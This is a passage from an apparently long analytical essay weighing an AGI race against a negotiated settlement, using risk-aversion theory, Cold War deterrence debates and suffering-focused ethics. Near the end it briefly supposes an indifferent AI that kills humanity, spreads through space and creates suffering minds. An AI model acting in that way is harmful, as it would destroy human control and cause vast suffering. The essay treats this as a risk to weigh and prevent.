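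A settlement with a greater chance of the worst outcome always fails this test. Just above the bottom of the scale, the cumulative probability is simply the probability of the worst outcome, which is higher under the settlement. Suppose someone cares only about avoiding rival lock-in and thinks all other outcomes are equally good. Their value function rises steeply from −100 to 0 and is flat from there on, which makes it concave. They choose the bid because it makes rival lock-in less likely, so not everyone with a concave value function prefers the settlement, as the test requires.

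If the AI disaster is the worst outcome, the settlement passes the test because its total is lower than the bid's at every level: 5 against 35, 27.5 against 75.5, and 37.5 against 80. Anyone with concave values should then settle, no matter how sharply their values curve.

Failing the test may not mean much, though, because one extreme person can break a unanimous verdict. *Meyer risk measures* (2025) cites an observation by Leshno and Levy that unrealistically risk-averse people can "hijack" such comparisons by refusing a lottery that nearly everyone would prefer to a sure payoff. Whether this objection applies to the race depends on the chance of rival lock-in under the settlement. At 20%, the dissenters include anyone who gives losses a weight above 1.25, which is not unrealistic. At 11%, only people with a weight above 20.6 dissent.

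*Meyer risk measures* also considers comparisons that count only people at least as risk averse as a chosen benchmark. This can turn disagreement into agreement on the other option. If the benchmark in the worked example is someone who values rival lock-in at −200, everyone at least as risk averse will prefer the bid or be indifferent, unless they value a settlement above own dominance.

### When more caution has a fixed direction

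Even when people with concave values disagree about whether to settle or race, a weaker kind of agreement is possible, in which greater risk aversion could only ever push people towards settling. *Playing It Safe* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2023) sets out when this is true. It builds on a classical result about two options with known probabilities. Each option has a curve showing its chance of ending at or below each level of value. If the settlement's curve starts lower and crosses the bid's curve just once, then whenever someone prefers the settlement, anyone more risk averse will prefer it too.

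In the worked example, the settlement's curve starts above the bid's, drops below it at 0 and rises above it again at 90. These two crossings are why the four advisers could change sides three times. When the disaster and rival lock-in swap values, the settlement's curve starts below the bid's and crosses it once, at 90.

Pease and Whitmeyer contribute a way to compare actions that does not depend on any particular probabilities. They call one action safer than another if greater risk aversion can only widen the range of beliefs at which someone prefers it. When there are two possible states of the world and each action is right in one of them, their condition is that being wrong with the safer action is no worse than being wrong with the other, and being right with it is no better than being right with the other.

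When the condition is applied to AGI, much depends on what a failed bid leads to. Suppose a settlement leads to rival lock-in (−100) if the rival cheats and is worth 90 if the rival keeps its word. A bid against a cheating rival would have led to own dominance (100). Suppose first that a bid against an honest rival would have ended in rival lock-in, perhaps because the honest rival was also the stronger one. A wrong choice then yields −100 whether it is to settle or to bid, while a right choice yields 90 for settling and 100 for bidding, so the settlement is the safer action under the condition.

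Now suppose that the bid would have ended in an AI disaster (0) instead. Settling wrongly is then worse than bidding wrongly, so settlement is no longer safer. The bid is not safer either, because bidding rightly brings 100 and settling rightly only 90. A government that fears the rival's rule more than an AI disaster therefore cannot call either settlement or racing the safe choice.

### When only the worst outcome counts

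As risk aversion grows without limit, a gamble's value depends more and more on its worst outcome. *Finding equilibria* (2025) proves a version of this for a measure that gives bad payoffs exponentially greater weight. In the limit, a gamble is worth its lowest payoff with a positive probability. A gamble between 40 and 0 is then worth 0, less than a sure payoff of 1.

Taken literally, this limit gives no advice about the race. Both options can end in rival lock-in, so both are worth −100. Maximin also leaves them tied. But at any high, finite level of risk aversion, the two options still differ slightly. If a measures risk aversion, their sure equivalents are approximately

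−100 − ln(p_lock-in)/a for the bid, and −100 − ln(q_lock-in)/a for the settlement.

With chances of 10% and 20%, the bid is better by about 0.69/a. This advantage shrinks towards zero as a grows but never disappears. No other difference between the two options affects the ranking, including the 30-percentage-point difference in the chance of the AI disaster.

Other rules reach the same ranking by breaking the tie directly. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* describes a form of maximin that compares the worst outcomes first and then, if they are the same, their probabilities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) treats one outcome as infinitely bad, ranks options by the probability of avoiding it, and uses the expected value of everything else only to break ties.

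These rules are hard to accept. Suppose a bid has a 10% chance of rival lock-in and otherwise ends in an AI disaster, while a settlement has a 10.1% chance of rival lock-in and otherwise holds. Someone who treats rival lock-in as infinitely bad must bid, giving up an almost 90% chance of a good future to reduce the risk of the worst one by a tenth of a percentage point. If a settlement that holds is worth 0.9, anyone whose K is below about 809 would refuse to bid. The case for dominance is much more plausible with a large finite K than with an infinite one.

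Even the claim that extreme aversion favours the less likely loss assumes that the loss is equally bad on both paths. A bid for dominance is a form of self-protection, in which the state uses resources to make a loss less likely but not smaller. Dionne and Eeckhoudt, in *Self-insurance, self-protection and increased risk aversion*, showed that more risk-averse people do not necessarily want more self-protection. Suppose someone with 100 has a 20% chance of losing 90 and can pay 5 to halve that chance. If they pay and still suffer the loss, they end up with 5 instead of 10, so someone who cares enough about the worst case will not pay.

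A state that loses a race might likewise be worse off than one whose rival cheats on a settlement, because it may have spent its wealth on the race and given the rival a reason for revenge. Suppose rival lock-in is 20% worse after a lost race, at −120 instead of −100, and the state is so averse to the worst outcomes that it counts −100 as −1,000 and −120 as −3,000. The bid is then worth −245 and the settlement −132.5, even though the bid halves the chance of rival lock-in. If rival lock-in were −100 on both paths, the bid would be worth −45 and the settlement would still be worth −132.5. Rival lock-in could instead be worse after a failed settlement, for example if the state had given up its means of defence, and extreme aversion would then favour the bid even more.

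### A parallel from the ethics of extinction

Worst-case arguments can support drastic actions. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers a donor choosing between a charity that prevents human extinction and one that works for a painless end to humanity. The best future in his model is a billion years of happy lives, and the worst is a billion years of misery, perhaps with most people enslaved to a small oligarchy. He makes the happy future a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so preventing extinction has the greater expected value. But a moderately risk-averse donor should fund the painless end, because extinction rules out the miserable future.

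Pettigrew's case closely parallels racing for AGI, because in both someone accepts a greater chance of one catastrophe to reduce the chance of a worse one. He expects many readers to treat his conclusion as a refutation of its premises, and stays neutral himself. A reader who rejects the conclusion should ask why the same reasoning is acceptable in a race for AGI. One possible answer is that a bid for dominance, unlike a quiet extinction, has a good chance of a good outcome.

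Pettigrew's kind of risk aversion also differs from a concave value function. He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, in which a cautious person keeps the values of outcomes the same but gives more weight to the worse ones. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a reduced version of the chance of doing at least that well. His moderately risk-averse person raises that chance to the power of 1.5, so they would be roughly indifferent between a sure 35 and an even chance of 100 or nothing.

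For the worked example, this gives

- bid: −100 + 100 × 0.9^1.5 + 100 × 0.55^1.5 ≈ 26.2
- settlement: −100 + 100 × 0.8^1.5 + 90 × 0.75^1.5 ≈ 30.0

The settlement's lead grows from 2.5 to 3.8. Under Buchak's theory, the settlement loses value because it carries a greater chance of rival lock-in, but the bid also loses value because its chance of a good outcome is only 55%, compared with the settlement's 75%. The bid comes out ahead only when the power reaches about 2.9, and a person that cautious would take a sure 14 over an even chance of 100 or nothing. Someone cautious in this way must be far more cautious to prefer the bid than someone who simply gives the rival's rule more weight.

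A government also takes these risks on behalf of other people. Pettigrew imagines the leader of eight roped climbers who must decide alone whether to go on. Five would continue and three would turn back, and if she falls, they all fall. He thinks she should turn back, because decisions that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more risk averse among them. The climbers all know that turning back is the cautious choice, but citizens who fear an AI disaster and citizens who fear the rival can both ask their government for caution and mean opposite policies.

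### How a floor on losses limits the argument

The case for racing gets its strength from a large K, so it matters whether K can grow without limit. Suppose that no outcome can be worse than −B on the scale where an AI disaster is 0 and own dominance is 1. Then K can be at most B, and the bid can be better only if

B(q_lock-in − p_lock-in) > s·q_holds − p_dominance.

In the worked example, K had to exceed 1.25. If B is 1, no fear of the rival, however strong, can justify the bid.

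A value function with such a floor cannot stay concave over an endless range of worse outcomes, because a concave curve gets steeper as outcomes get worse and would eventually fall below any floor. The curve must flatten out somewhere, and there the person becomes willing to gamble. They will risk a much worse outcome for a small chance of improvement, because they value the worse outcome only slightly less than their current one.

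Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* finds a floor on how bad a world can be implausible, partly because making a world near the floor vastly worse would hardly change its value. On one kind of view with a floor, it would then be worth accepting enormous extra suffering in exchange for a small amount of good. On another, it would be worth taking a 50-50 gamble between enormous extra suffering and just enough good to make up for the existing suffering. The essay also argues that any dystopia could be twice as bad if it were much bigger or its suffering were worse.

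The essay compares three views on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. Two of them put the worst feasible future at −1. The third, which caps how good outcomes can be but not how bad, puts it at −10,000. These figures are limits on how bad a rival's rule could be, not estimates of how bad it would be. The limit on K also depends on what winning would achieve. One of the two views that put the worst future at −1 has no cap in either direction, and it values a happy, free society confined to the solar system at only 0.0001. If a state would build only such a society after winning, K could be as high as 10,000 even on this view, but only if the rival would create the worst feasible future if it won.

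Someone unsure which of the three views is right might give each equal weight and average the values they assign. The worst feasible future then has an average value of about −3,334, nearly all of it from the view that limits how good a future can be but not how bad. Forethought applies this method to a choice between a cautious option and an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of the solar-system utopia and no chance of dystopia. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future and a 10% chance of dystopia. Averaging strongly favours the cautious option, but the ambitious one looks far better under another way of comparing the views.

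The cautious option wins so clearly because it has no chance of dystopia. If 11 percentage points were moved from its chance of utopia to dystopia, the same averaging would favour the ambitious option by about 34 times the difference between extinction and the best feasible future. A settlement that might fail is like this altered option, so results about the original option do not apply to it.

MacAskill explains that Forethought's series is generally about making good futures better and mostly sets aside futures that are worse than nothing, though he adds that preventing those could be the top priority on some values. Its findings about caution apply mainly to the upper part of the scale, where curvature favours settling.

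He does offer one estimate for the lower part. In unpublished work, he concludes that bad things such as suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as good things such as happiness. If the rival's rule would contain as much bad as the state's own dominance would contain good, K is between 4 and 10. With the other numbers from the worked example, the bid is the better choice at a K of 4 if the settlement has a 15% chance of ending in rival lock-in, and at a K of 10 if that chance is 12%. But even a harsh tyranny could contain a great deal of ordinary happiness, which would lower K.

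## Choosing between two disasters when the odds are unknown

A government deciding whether to race for AGI would not know the probabilities that the worked example assumed. It might have little more than a view about which disaster was more likely. In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers argued over a choice of the same form, in which the odds were also unknown. The United States could keep its nuclear weapons and risk a nuclear war, or give them up and risk Soviet domination.

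Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), treats it as common ground between supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence that no goal could justify launching a nuclear war. Some people concluded that the West should get rid of its nuclear weapons, because no sane or moral war could involve them, while others concluded that it should keep them, because only deterrence could safely prevent nuclear war.

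### Red or dead

The popular version of the debate was about whether it would be better to be "red" or dead. Jefferson McMahan suggests in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986) that people who feared nuclear war more than they feared the Soviets tended to oppose nuclear weapons, while those who feared the Soviets more tended to support them.

McMahan thinks the slogan oversimplifies, because no policy offered a straight choice between the two outcomes. But which outcome is worse still matters, because someone who thinks nuclear war is worse can accept a higher chance of domination in return for a lower chance of war.

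Someone who uses the slogan to say they would rather die than live under Soviet rule is speaking only about their own life. Even if their whole country agreed, that preference would leave out people in enemy and neutral countries, as well as future generations. The same is true of a citizen who would rather risk an AI disaster than live under a rival, since the disaster would also harm countries that had no part in the race.

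### Ranked odds and the usual rules

The philosopher Gregory Kavka defended nuclear deterrence in a 1980 paper, which he revised for his book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987). He compares two policies for a superpower, minimum deterrence and unilateral nuclear disarmament. He thinks nuclear war would be a worse disaster than domination by the other superpower, but that war is less likely under deterrence than domination would be under disarmament.

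Choosing the policy with the higher expected utility requires numbers for how likely and how bad each disaster is. Suppose nuclear war is ten times as bad as domination, and disarmament carries a 30% chance of domination. Deterrence is then better only if it carries less than a 3% chance of war. Someone who knows only that war is less likely than domination cannot tell whether its chance is 2% or 20%. As Seager explains in *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?* (1984), Kavka relies on a rough idea of how likely the outcomes are under each policy, but stresses that nobody reliably knows the probability of nuclear war.

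Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, so it needs no probabilities. If the worst outcome of deterrence is war, the worst outcome of disarmament is domination, and war is the worse of the two, a state that follows maximin will disarm, even if domination is then almost certain. Kavka's chooser knows which disaster is likelier, but maximin makes no use of that information.

### When both paths share a worst outcome

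Maximin favours disarmament only if disarmament rules out nuclear war. If a disarmed United States might rearm in a crisis and then fight a nuclear war, that war is the worst outcome of both policies. Maximin then favours neither policy, however small the chance of such a war.

The philosopher Douglas Lackey makes a related point in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* (1986), a review of Kenny's book. Everyone agrees, rightly or wrongly, that the main purpose of deterrence is to prevent nuclear war. Lackey therefore thinks we should compare policies by their chances of preventing it, and that it is a mistake to treat them as having different worst outcomes. In his view, Kenny dwells on how terrible a nuclear war would be and never answers people who think war is very unlikely with deterrence and nearly certain without it. Kenny holds that nobody knows the probabilities, whereas Lackey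 would rather argue at length that his opponents' estimates are false.

A race for AGI and a settlement can each end in either a rival's permanent rule or an AI disaster. They therefore have the same worst case, whichever outcome is worse, and maximin ranks them equally. Describing how terrible a rival's rule or extinction would be doesn't break the tie.

One way to break the tie between bidding for dominance and seeking a settlement is to set aside the worst outcome they share and compare the next worst, and so on until the options differ. Both options can end in either disaster, so they first differ in their best outcomes, which are the state's own dominance and a settlement that holds. Under this rule, which is meant for cautious people, the choice would depend entirely on which success the state finds more attractive, and a state that prefers dominance to a settlement would race.

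The other tie-break, choosing the option that makes the worst outcome less likely, brings back the need to know something about the odds.

Defenders of worst-case rules sometimes reply that the rules are meant for situations in which nobody has usable probabilities. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* examines this defence of the precautionary principle, a well-known worst-case rule. The principle's defenders say that Peterson's impossibility results do not apply under deep uncertainty. The paper extends the results to such cases, so not knowing the odds is not enough to defend the principle against them.

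### Minimising the chance of any disaster

Kavka proposes a different rule, the Disaster Avoidance Principle, which McMahan quotes from the 1980 paper. It applies to a choice between potential disasters under "two-dimensional uncertainty", meaning the chooser has no reliable figures for the probabilities or values of the outcomes but is confident about how to rank them. In that situation, Kavka writes, "it is rational to select the alternative that minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence".

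Under this principle he favors deterrence, because he thinks it offers the better chance of avoiding both nuclear war and Soviet domination. He considers it the rational choice even though it carries the greater chance of the worse disaster, and he concludes that a utilitarian may permit it.

This conclusion supports a larger moral argument. Kavka accepts that it would be wrong to kill millions of innocent people in retaliation for a nuclear attack, but argues that a state may sincerely intend to do so if the intention is likely to prevent an enormous and unjust harm and there is little risk of having to act on it. His defence works only if deterrence does more good than harm, so he needs a way to compare the two without reliable numbers.

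But Kavka's ranking may not be enough to apply the principle. McMahan points out that it compares the chance of war under deterrence with the chance of domination under disarmament, and leaves out the chances of domination under deterrence and war under disarmament. Suppose deterrence carries a 10% chance of war and disarmament a 15% chance of domination, as Kavka's ranking allows. The total chance of disaster under each policy still depends on the two omitted probabilities.

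| | Domination under deterrence | War under disarmament | Any disaster under deterrence | Any disaster under disarmament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 2% | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| Second case | 8% | 1% | 18% | 16% |

Deterrence is safer in the first case, and disarmament is safer in the second. To be sure that deterrence is safer without knowing the odds, Kavka would also need war under disarmament to be at least as likely as domination under deterrence. McMahan doubts this. He thinks war would be very unlikely after disarmament, and notes that even keen supporters of deterrence warned that small strategic weaknesses could let the Soviets coerce the United States into surrender.

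Kavka accepts that his principle has a limit. He says that if war is very likely under deterrence, there is little hope of avoiding disaster altogether, and it becomes more important to make the disaster as small as possible. He thinks the probability of war is low enough for his principle to apply, but McMahan thinks it is significant.

The principle also makes sense only when the two disasters are comparably bad, because it doesn't account for how much worse one is than the other. Nobody should accept a 10% chance of death to avoid a 15% chance of a broken leg, even if both count as disasters.

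### What Kavka's principle means for a race

Anyone who uses Kavka's principle to justify a race for AGI has to show that racing carries the smaller total chance of disaster. In the worked example, that total is 45% for the bid and 25% for the settlement, so the principle supports the settlement. Kavka, however, used it to defend a nuclear arsenal.

The rankings alone also favour the settlement. An AI disaster under the bid is likelier than rival lock-in under the settlement, and rival lock-in under the bid is likelier than an AI disaster under the settlement. Someone who thinks a race would be fairly safe could reverse both rankings, and the principle would then favour the bid. But their case would rest on the safety of racing rather than on a special fear of the rival.

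The worst-case argument for racing needs that dread to make K large. When the settlement had a 12% chance of ending in rival lock-in, K had to be nearly 10 to justify the bid. Rival lock-in would then be a loss almost eleven times as great as an AI disaster, with both losses measured from one's own dominance. Someone who fears the rival that much cannot appeal to Kavka, because the two disasters would no longer be comparable in size.

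Deterrence also differs from a bid for dominance in that it aims to preserve the status quo. If it succeeds, the deterring state never has to carry out its threat, whereas a successful bid for dominance gives one state lasting power over all the others. Kavka's case for an arsenal may therefore support keeping enough AI capability to resist coercion more than it supports trying to dominate.

Kavka also argues for choosing a reliable deterrent over a gentler one. A state could threaten to hit only military and economic targets far from cities, or could wait until after an attack to decide whether to retaliate. He thinks the nuclear powers of his day were so cautious that a weaker threat might well have deterred them. But a future leader might be more willing to gamble, and others might take years to notice, as the Western democracies did with Hitler. Kavka therefore wants a deterrent that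 would work against leaders nobody can foresee. The same concern counts against any AGI settlement that depends on the good sense of the present rulers, and against a state's own dominance, which later governments would inherit.

### Counting the dead

Lackey reached the opposite conclusion about deterrence on utilitarian grounds. *Immoral Risks* (1985) summarises an argument he had published three years earlier. He estimated that a two-sided nuclear war, the most likely kind under deterrence, would cause at least fifteen times as many casualties as a one-sided attack, the most likely kind after American disarmament. If lives are the main measure, deterrence is better only if it makes war more than fifteen times less likely than an attack would be after disarmament, and Lackey did not believe that it did.

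If disarmament carried a 30% chance of attack, for instance, deterrence would have to keep the chance of war below 2% to have lower expected casualties. If the chance of war is 10% instead, and these are the only possible disasters, Kavka's principle still favours deterrence because 10% is less than 30%. But expected casualties are five times as high under deterrence as under disarmament. By Lackey's method, the principle can be badly wrong when one disaster is far bigger than the other.

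It also requires less than full knowledge of the odds. The chooser can judge that one probability is, say, no more than five times the other without knowing either. This is easier than estimating either probability but harder than ranking them.

Applying this method to AGI requires a substitute for the factor of fifteen. Casualty counts would leave out the main fear about a rival's rule, which is how people would have to live under it. If only deaths counted, a bloodless tyranny would register as no loss, and a state would choose whichever path made extinction less likely. For the fear of the rival to affect the choice, the comparison must give some weight to the quality of life under its rule, and that weight is much harder to estimate than the casualties of a war.

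### McMahan's trade-off

McMahan also argues against deterrence, but he compares nuclear war with Soviet domination and includes the effects on future generations.

1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for future generations, for people in the United States and its allies, and for everyone else, including the Soviets.
2. Preventing nuclear war is therefore considerably more important than preventing Soviet domination.
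3. Deterrence will probably prevent Soviet domination, but it has a significant chance of leading to nuclear war, even within about 30 years.
4. If the United States gave up its nuclear weapons and relied on non-nuclear defence, war would become less likely and domination more likely. The chance of domination would not rise by significantly more than the chance of war fell.
5. No other bad effects of disarmament would outweigh the reduced chance of war.
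6. A policy is better if it lowers the chance of a very bad outcome, even if it raises the chance of a significantly less bad one. The rise must not be significantly greater than the fall, and the policy must not have other effects that outweigh the benefit.
7. Disarmament with non-nuclear defence is therefore better than the existing policy of deterrence.

McMahan says the acceptable rise in the chance of domination depends on how much worse war would be, though he doesn't give an exact figure. If war is ten times as bad, it can be worth raising the chance of domination by up to ten percentage points for each point taken off the chance of war. He allows for an exception when disarmament would make domination almost certain, since it might then be rational to keep the weapons and hope to avoid both disasters.

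He disagrees with Kavka less than this suggests. He criticizes the deterrence policy of the time, and thinks a minimal deterrent, the smallest arsenal that could reliably prevent a nuclear attack, might be better than that policy in some respects and worse in none. Kavka also thinks a minimal deterrent would be far better than what the superpowers were doing. People debating whether to race or settle can likewise overlook policies between the two.

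The 30 years in the argument matter because deterrence has to work every year, and a 1% annual chance of war adds up to about 26% over three decades. For AGI, the settlement has to keep working. A 0.75% annual chance of failure would add up to the worked example's 20% chance of rival lock-in over 30 years. Most of the risk of a race, by contrast, comes before someone wins it.

McMahan argues that life under Soviet domination would be worth living. Most people already under Soviet rule found their lives worth living, and he sees no reason to think Westerners would be different. For many people elsewhere, Soviet domination might be no worse than what they had. He asks whether a reader would rather be a dissident in 1980s Poland or in Iran under the American-backed Shah. He adds that nuclear war would not preserve the freedoms the West was defending, since any government that emerged afterwards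 would probably be authoritarian too.

His view does not change because some people would rather die than live under Soviet rule. They could still choose death under Soviet domination, whereas a nuclear war would also kill people who wanted to live. He also rejects the idea that people who would risk their lives for their country should be willing to risk nuclear destruction for it. A soldier may accept death because others will survive, but that reason is missing when everybody might die. The same reply applies to someone who would risk an AI disaster out of patriotism.

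### Future generations

The most important part of McMahan's argument concerns future people. In 1983, when most scientists thought nuclear war was unlikely to cause human extinction, he argued that it could, and that even a war with survivors would greatly reduce the number of future people and the quality of their lives. A later note adds that research on nuclear winter had made extinction seem much more likely.

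An opponent could say that people who never exist lose nothing, while people born under Soviet rule suffer from it. McMahan replies with an observation by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Soviet domination would change who met whom and when they had children, so eventually everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. If their lives were worth living, domination would not have made them worse off. The reason to spare future people from domination must therefore be impersonal, and McMahan thinks that, from an impersonal point of view, ensuring that future generations exist matters more than sparing them from domination.

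He supports this with an argument about creating people. Other things being equal, it would be wrong to create a person whose life would be too miserable to be worth living, because doing so would harm that person. By the same reasoning, creating someone with a life worth living benefits that person, and there is some moral reason to benefit people. Extinction would also end the development of human culture, and many present projects would lose their meaning. A reader who thinks there is no moral reason to create happy people can reject the first argument and still accept the points about culture and meaning.

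For AGI, this reasoning at first favours a settlement. An AI disaster could end human history at least as surely as a nuclear war. In the worked example, the settlement cuts the chance of an AI disaster by 30 percentage points and raises the chance of a rival's permanent rule by only 10. If the AI disaster is the worse outcome, the settlement easily passes McMahan's test.

### If domination never ends

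McMahan adds that Soviet domination "could not be expected to last forever", but people who fear a rival's AGI worry that its domination would be permanent. Suppose a free future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a future in which domination eventually ends is worth 99. Extinction is then a loss of 100 and domination a loss of 1, so it is worth accepting up to 100 extra percentage points of domination risk to reduce the risk of extinction by one point. If domination is permanent and the resulting future is worth only 20, domination is a loss of 80, and only 1.25 extra points are worth accepting for the same reduction.

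The settlement in the worked example would still pass, because it raises the risk of lock-in by only a third of a percentage point for each point it cuts from the risk of disaster. But a settlement that lowered the chance of an AI disaster by 5 points and raised the chance of rival lock-in by 10 would pass only if domination were temporary. Permanence therefore greatly weakens McMahan's argument but does not reverse it, provided life under the rival is still worth living.

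His estimate of the danger of domination also depends on obstacles that AGI might remove. He thought the Soviets would be unable to control a large and hostile American population. He also thought the United States would probably try to rearm if threatened, and that other frightened countries might build their own nuclear weapons. A rival with obedient robot police and near-perfect surveillance would find a hostile population much easier to control, and a decisive lead in AGI could leave nobody time to rearm. If these obstacles would still stop the rival, permanent rule is unlikely.

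Giving up AGI unilaterally would also reduce the danger less than McMahan expected nuclear disarmament to. He thought the Soviets would have little reason to start a large nuclear war if the United States disarmed. A state that gives up AGI cannot count on similar protection, because a rival could still lose control of its own system. His argument therefore applies better to a settlement that restrains both sides than to one state holding back.

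His assumption that life under domination would be worth living is weakened the most when the argument is applied to AGI. He could point to millions of people already living under Soviet rule, but nobody has lived under a regime with AGI. Such a regime might be able to prevent its subjects from choosing death, which would undermine his reply to those who preferred death to domination. And if it made most lives worse than no life at all, his argument about birth would instead imply that extinction was the lesser disaster, because the principle that gives a reason to create happy people also gives a reason not to create miserable ones.

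Even this would not justify the bid in the worked example under McMahan's test. The bid lowers the chance of rival lock-in by 10 points but raises the chance of an AI disaster by 30, and McMahan accepts such a trade only when the rise is not significantly greater than the fall. A defender of the bid would have to claim that the rival's rule would be so much worse than extinction that reducing its probability by one point was worth adding three points of extinction risk.

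## What suffering-focused views fear most

A suffering-focused view makes it easier to accept that a rival's rule could be far worse than extinction, a claim many people would doubt. Extinction would end human suffering, whereas a tyranny might prolong it forever. McMahan fears extinction mainly because of the value of future lives worth living, which matters little to someone whose priority is preventing suffering.

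This suffering-focused ranking does not follow from concave values, so it needs its own argument. Someone might count suffering linearly, so that two victims are exactly twice as bad as one, and give happiness no weight. They would not be risk-averse, but they would still prefer extinction to a flourishing civilisation in which one person in a million was tortured. Someone with steeply concave values could easily prefer the civilisation. How sharply a person's values curve therefore doesn't determine which outcome they should fear most.

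Milder views give happiness some weight. Suppose that under some regime, nine people in ten have lives worth 10 units of happiness each, while the tenth endures 50 units of suffering. Every ten people then have a total of 90 units of happiness and 50 of suffering. The regime is better than extinction if the two count equally, but worse if a unit of suffering counts more than 1.8 times as much as a unit of happiness. If only one person in a hundred suffered this way, suffering would have to count almost 20 times as much for the regime to be worse than extinction. On MacAskill's estimate that bad things should get four to ten times the weight of good ones, the first regime is worse than extinction and the second is better.

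A view that gives happiness no weight ranks extinction above any future that contains suffering, including one in which the state itself is dominant. The earlier scale, which puts an AI disaster at 0 and the state's own dominance at 1, doesn't fit such a view. One has to compare the outcomes directly by how much suffering they contain.

### Four outcomes compared

The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the term s-risk for a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale. It notes that such suffering might arise from malevolence, accident or conflict. Three of the four outcomes below correspond to these causes, and the fourth is extinction.

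| Outcome | Main sources of suffering | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Rival lock-in | Repression and deliberate cruelty | As long as the regime, which nobody can remove |
| Extinction | The deaths themselves | Briefly for humans; wild animals might go on suffering |
| A world run by indifferent AI systems | Minds that the systems create and use | Possibly billions of years |
| War or carried-out threats | Fighting, and suffering created as leverage | From days to as long as a machine keeps carrying out a threat |

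The case for considering extinction less bad than permanent tyranny is mostly about duration. Even a painful extinction would cause limited suffering, because each victim's suffering would end at death and nobody would be born afterwards. A tyranny that lasted a million years could harm thousands of generations, and it could have even more victims if it spread into space or kept digital minds.

This ranking gives no one a reason to cause extinction. Nearly everyone wants to go on living, and most suffering-focused views allow for that wish. Anyone who endangered other people's lives would also lose the cooperation needed to prevent suffering. A catastrophe meant to end humanity might also leave survivors, who could rebuild a technological civilisation with harsher politics.

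The ranking is also less relevant to a race for AGI than it seems. A pandemic that killed everyone would end technological progress on Earth, but an AI system that killed everyone would probably survive and keep pursuing its goals. The extinction that a race is most likely to cause may therefore leave machines in charge.

### Machines that don't care

An AI system indifferent to humans might cause suffering as a side effect, even though it would have no reason to be cruel. It might spread through space, since more energy and raw material help with almost any large goal. It might create other minds to run its factories and do its research, and those minds might learn through something like pain. It might also simulate the evolution of life in enough detail for the simulated animals to suffer. A system with no concern for suffering would not give up even a little efficiency to spare these minds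 and animals.

Nobody knows whether software can suffer. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it can, and the system would run a million times as many minds as there are people today. The expected number of minds able to suffer is then 50,000 times the present human population. That figure depends entirely on the guessed numbers, and a system that could do its work with unconscious software might cause no suffering. But the calculation shows why someone who counts suffering linearly can't treat an indifferent AI as equivalent to extinction. The system might create happy minds too, but they would not offset the suffering for someone who gives happiness no weight.

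A botched attempt to build a caring AI could cause more suffering than an indifferent AI would. A system told to create as many happy minds as possible, but given a flawed definition of happiness, might fill the universe with miserable ones. A system with an unrelated goal would have less reason to create minds. Careful safety work could prevent such near misses, which are more likely in a hurried project.

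### Cruel and fanatical rulers

The argument that tyranny is the worst outcome starts from the fact that some people want others to suffer. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) considers leaders who score very high on at least some of four traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered that their loved ones watch. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and his minister Albert Speer said that Hitler watched the film of the hangings again and again.

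Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient AGI and a way to become immortal by uploading his mind to a computer. If he gained permanent control of the Earth, nobody would be left to keep his sadism in check. Advanced technology might also let him create suffering on an unprecedented scale, and his victims might be unable to escape it even by dying.

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that some of their evidence is weak. Historians may notice signs of malevolence more readily in rulers who did great harm, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better than personality does. They also note that some autocrats seem to have been more benevolent, such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. An autocratic rival is therefore not necessarily cruel, but permanent rule gives many chances for a cruel ruler to take power.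 If each new ruler has a 5% chance of being a sadist, the chance of at least one in twenty successions is about 64%.

A ruler can also cause extreme suffering out of conviction. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanatics by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and their willingness to use any means. It finds that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800. Fanatics often believe that their enemies deserve to suffer and that punishing them is good in itself. A regime that tortures people for this reason may never stop, even once its power is secure and it no longer needs torture to keep it.

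The essay reports an original survey of how common this attitude is, covering 3,082 adults in six countries and analysing the 1,084 who met its quality criteria. To count as holding the attitude, participants had to agree that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever. They also had to answer "forever" when asked separately how long the worst people should feel unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of participants met all these conditions, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

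The authors warn that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable, that many participants contradicted themselves, and that the online samples did not represent whole populations. Very few of the people who gave these answers would build a hell, and even fewer will control a superintelligent AI. The survey is better evidence that the wish exists in many countries, including democracies, than that any government would act on it.

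Such a regime may also be impossible to correct from within. Some people hope an AI would serve its owner's considered values, meaning what he would want after learning more and reflecting. But according to the essay, many fanatics wish to be more devout rather than wiser or kinder, and an AI that served this ideal might harden their views.

The essay concludes that the worst futures may come from AI that does exactly what its owner wants. This danger, like rule by a dictator's AI successor, therefore depends on the rival being able to control its AI. The most fanatical governments are also not the most likely to win a race. The essay counts only three authoritarian states governed by clearly fanatical ideologies, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together produce about 0.5% of the world's economic output. It describes the Chinese government as authoritarian and repressive but pragmatic.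 Anyone who fears a rival's rule because of what fanatics have done has to show that the rival is fanatical or would become so.

### Threats, war and haste

Conflict can produce extreme suffering even if neither side enjoys causing it. Suppose one power threatens to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless another, which cares deeply about suffering, hands over resources. The second power may refuse because giving in would invite more threats. The first may then carry out its threat so that others will believe the next one. A suffering-focused government would be an especially tempting target because such threats give more leverage over those who care more about suffering.

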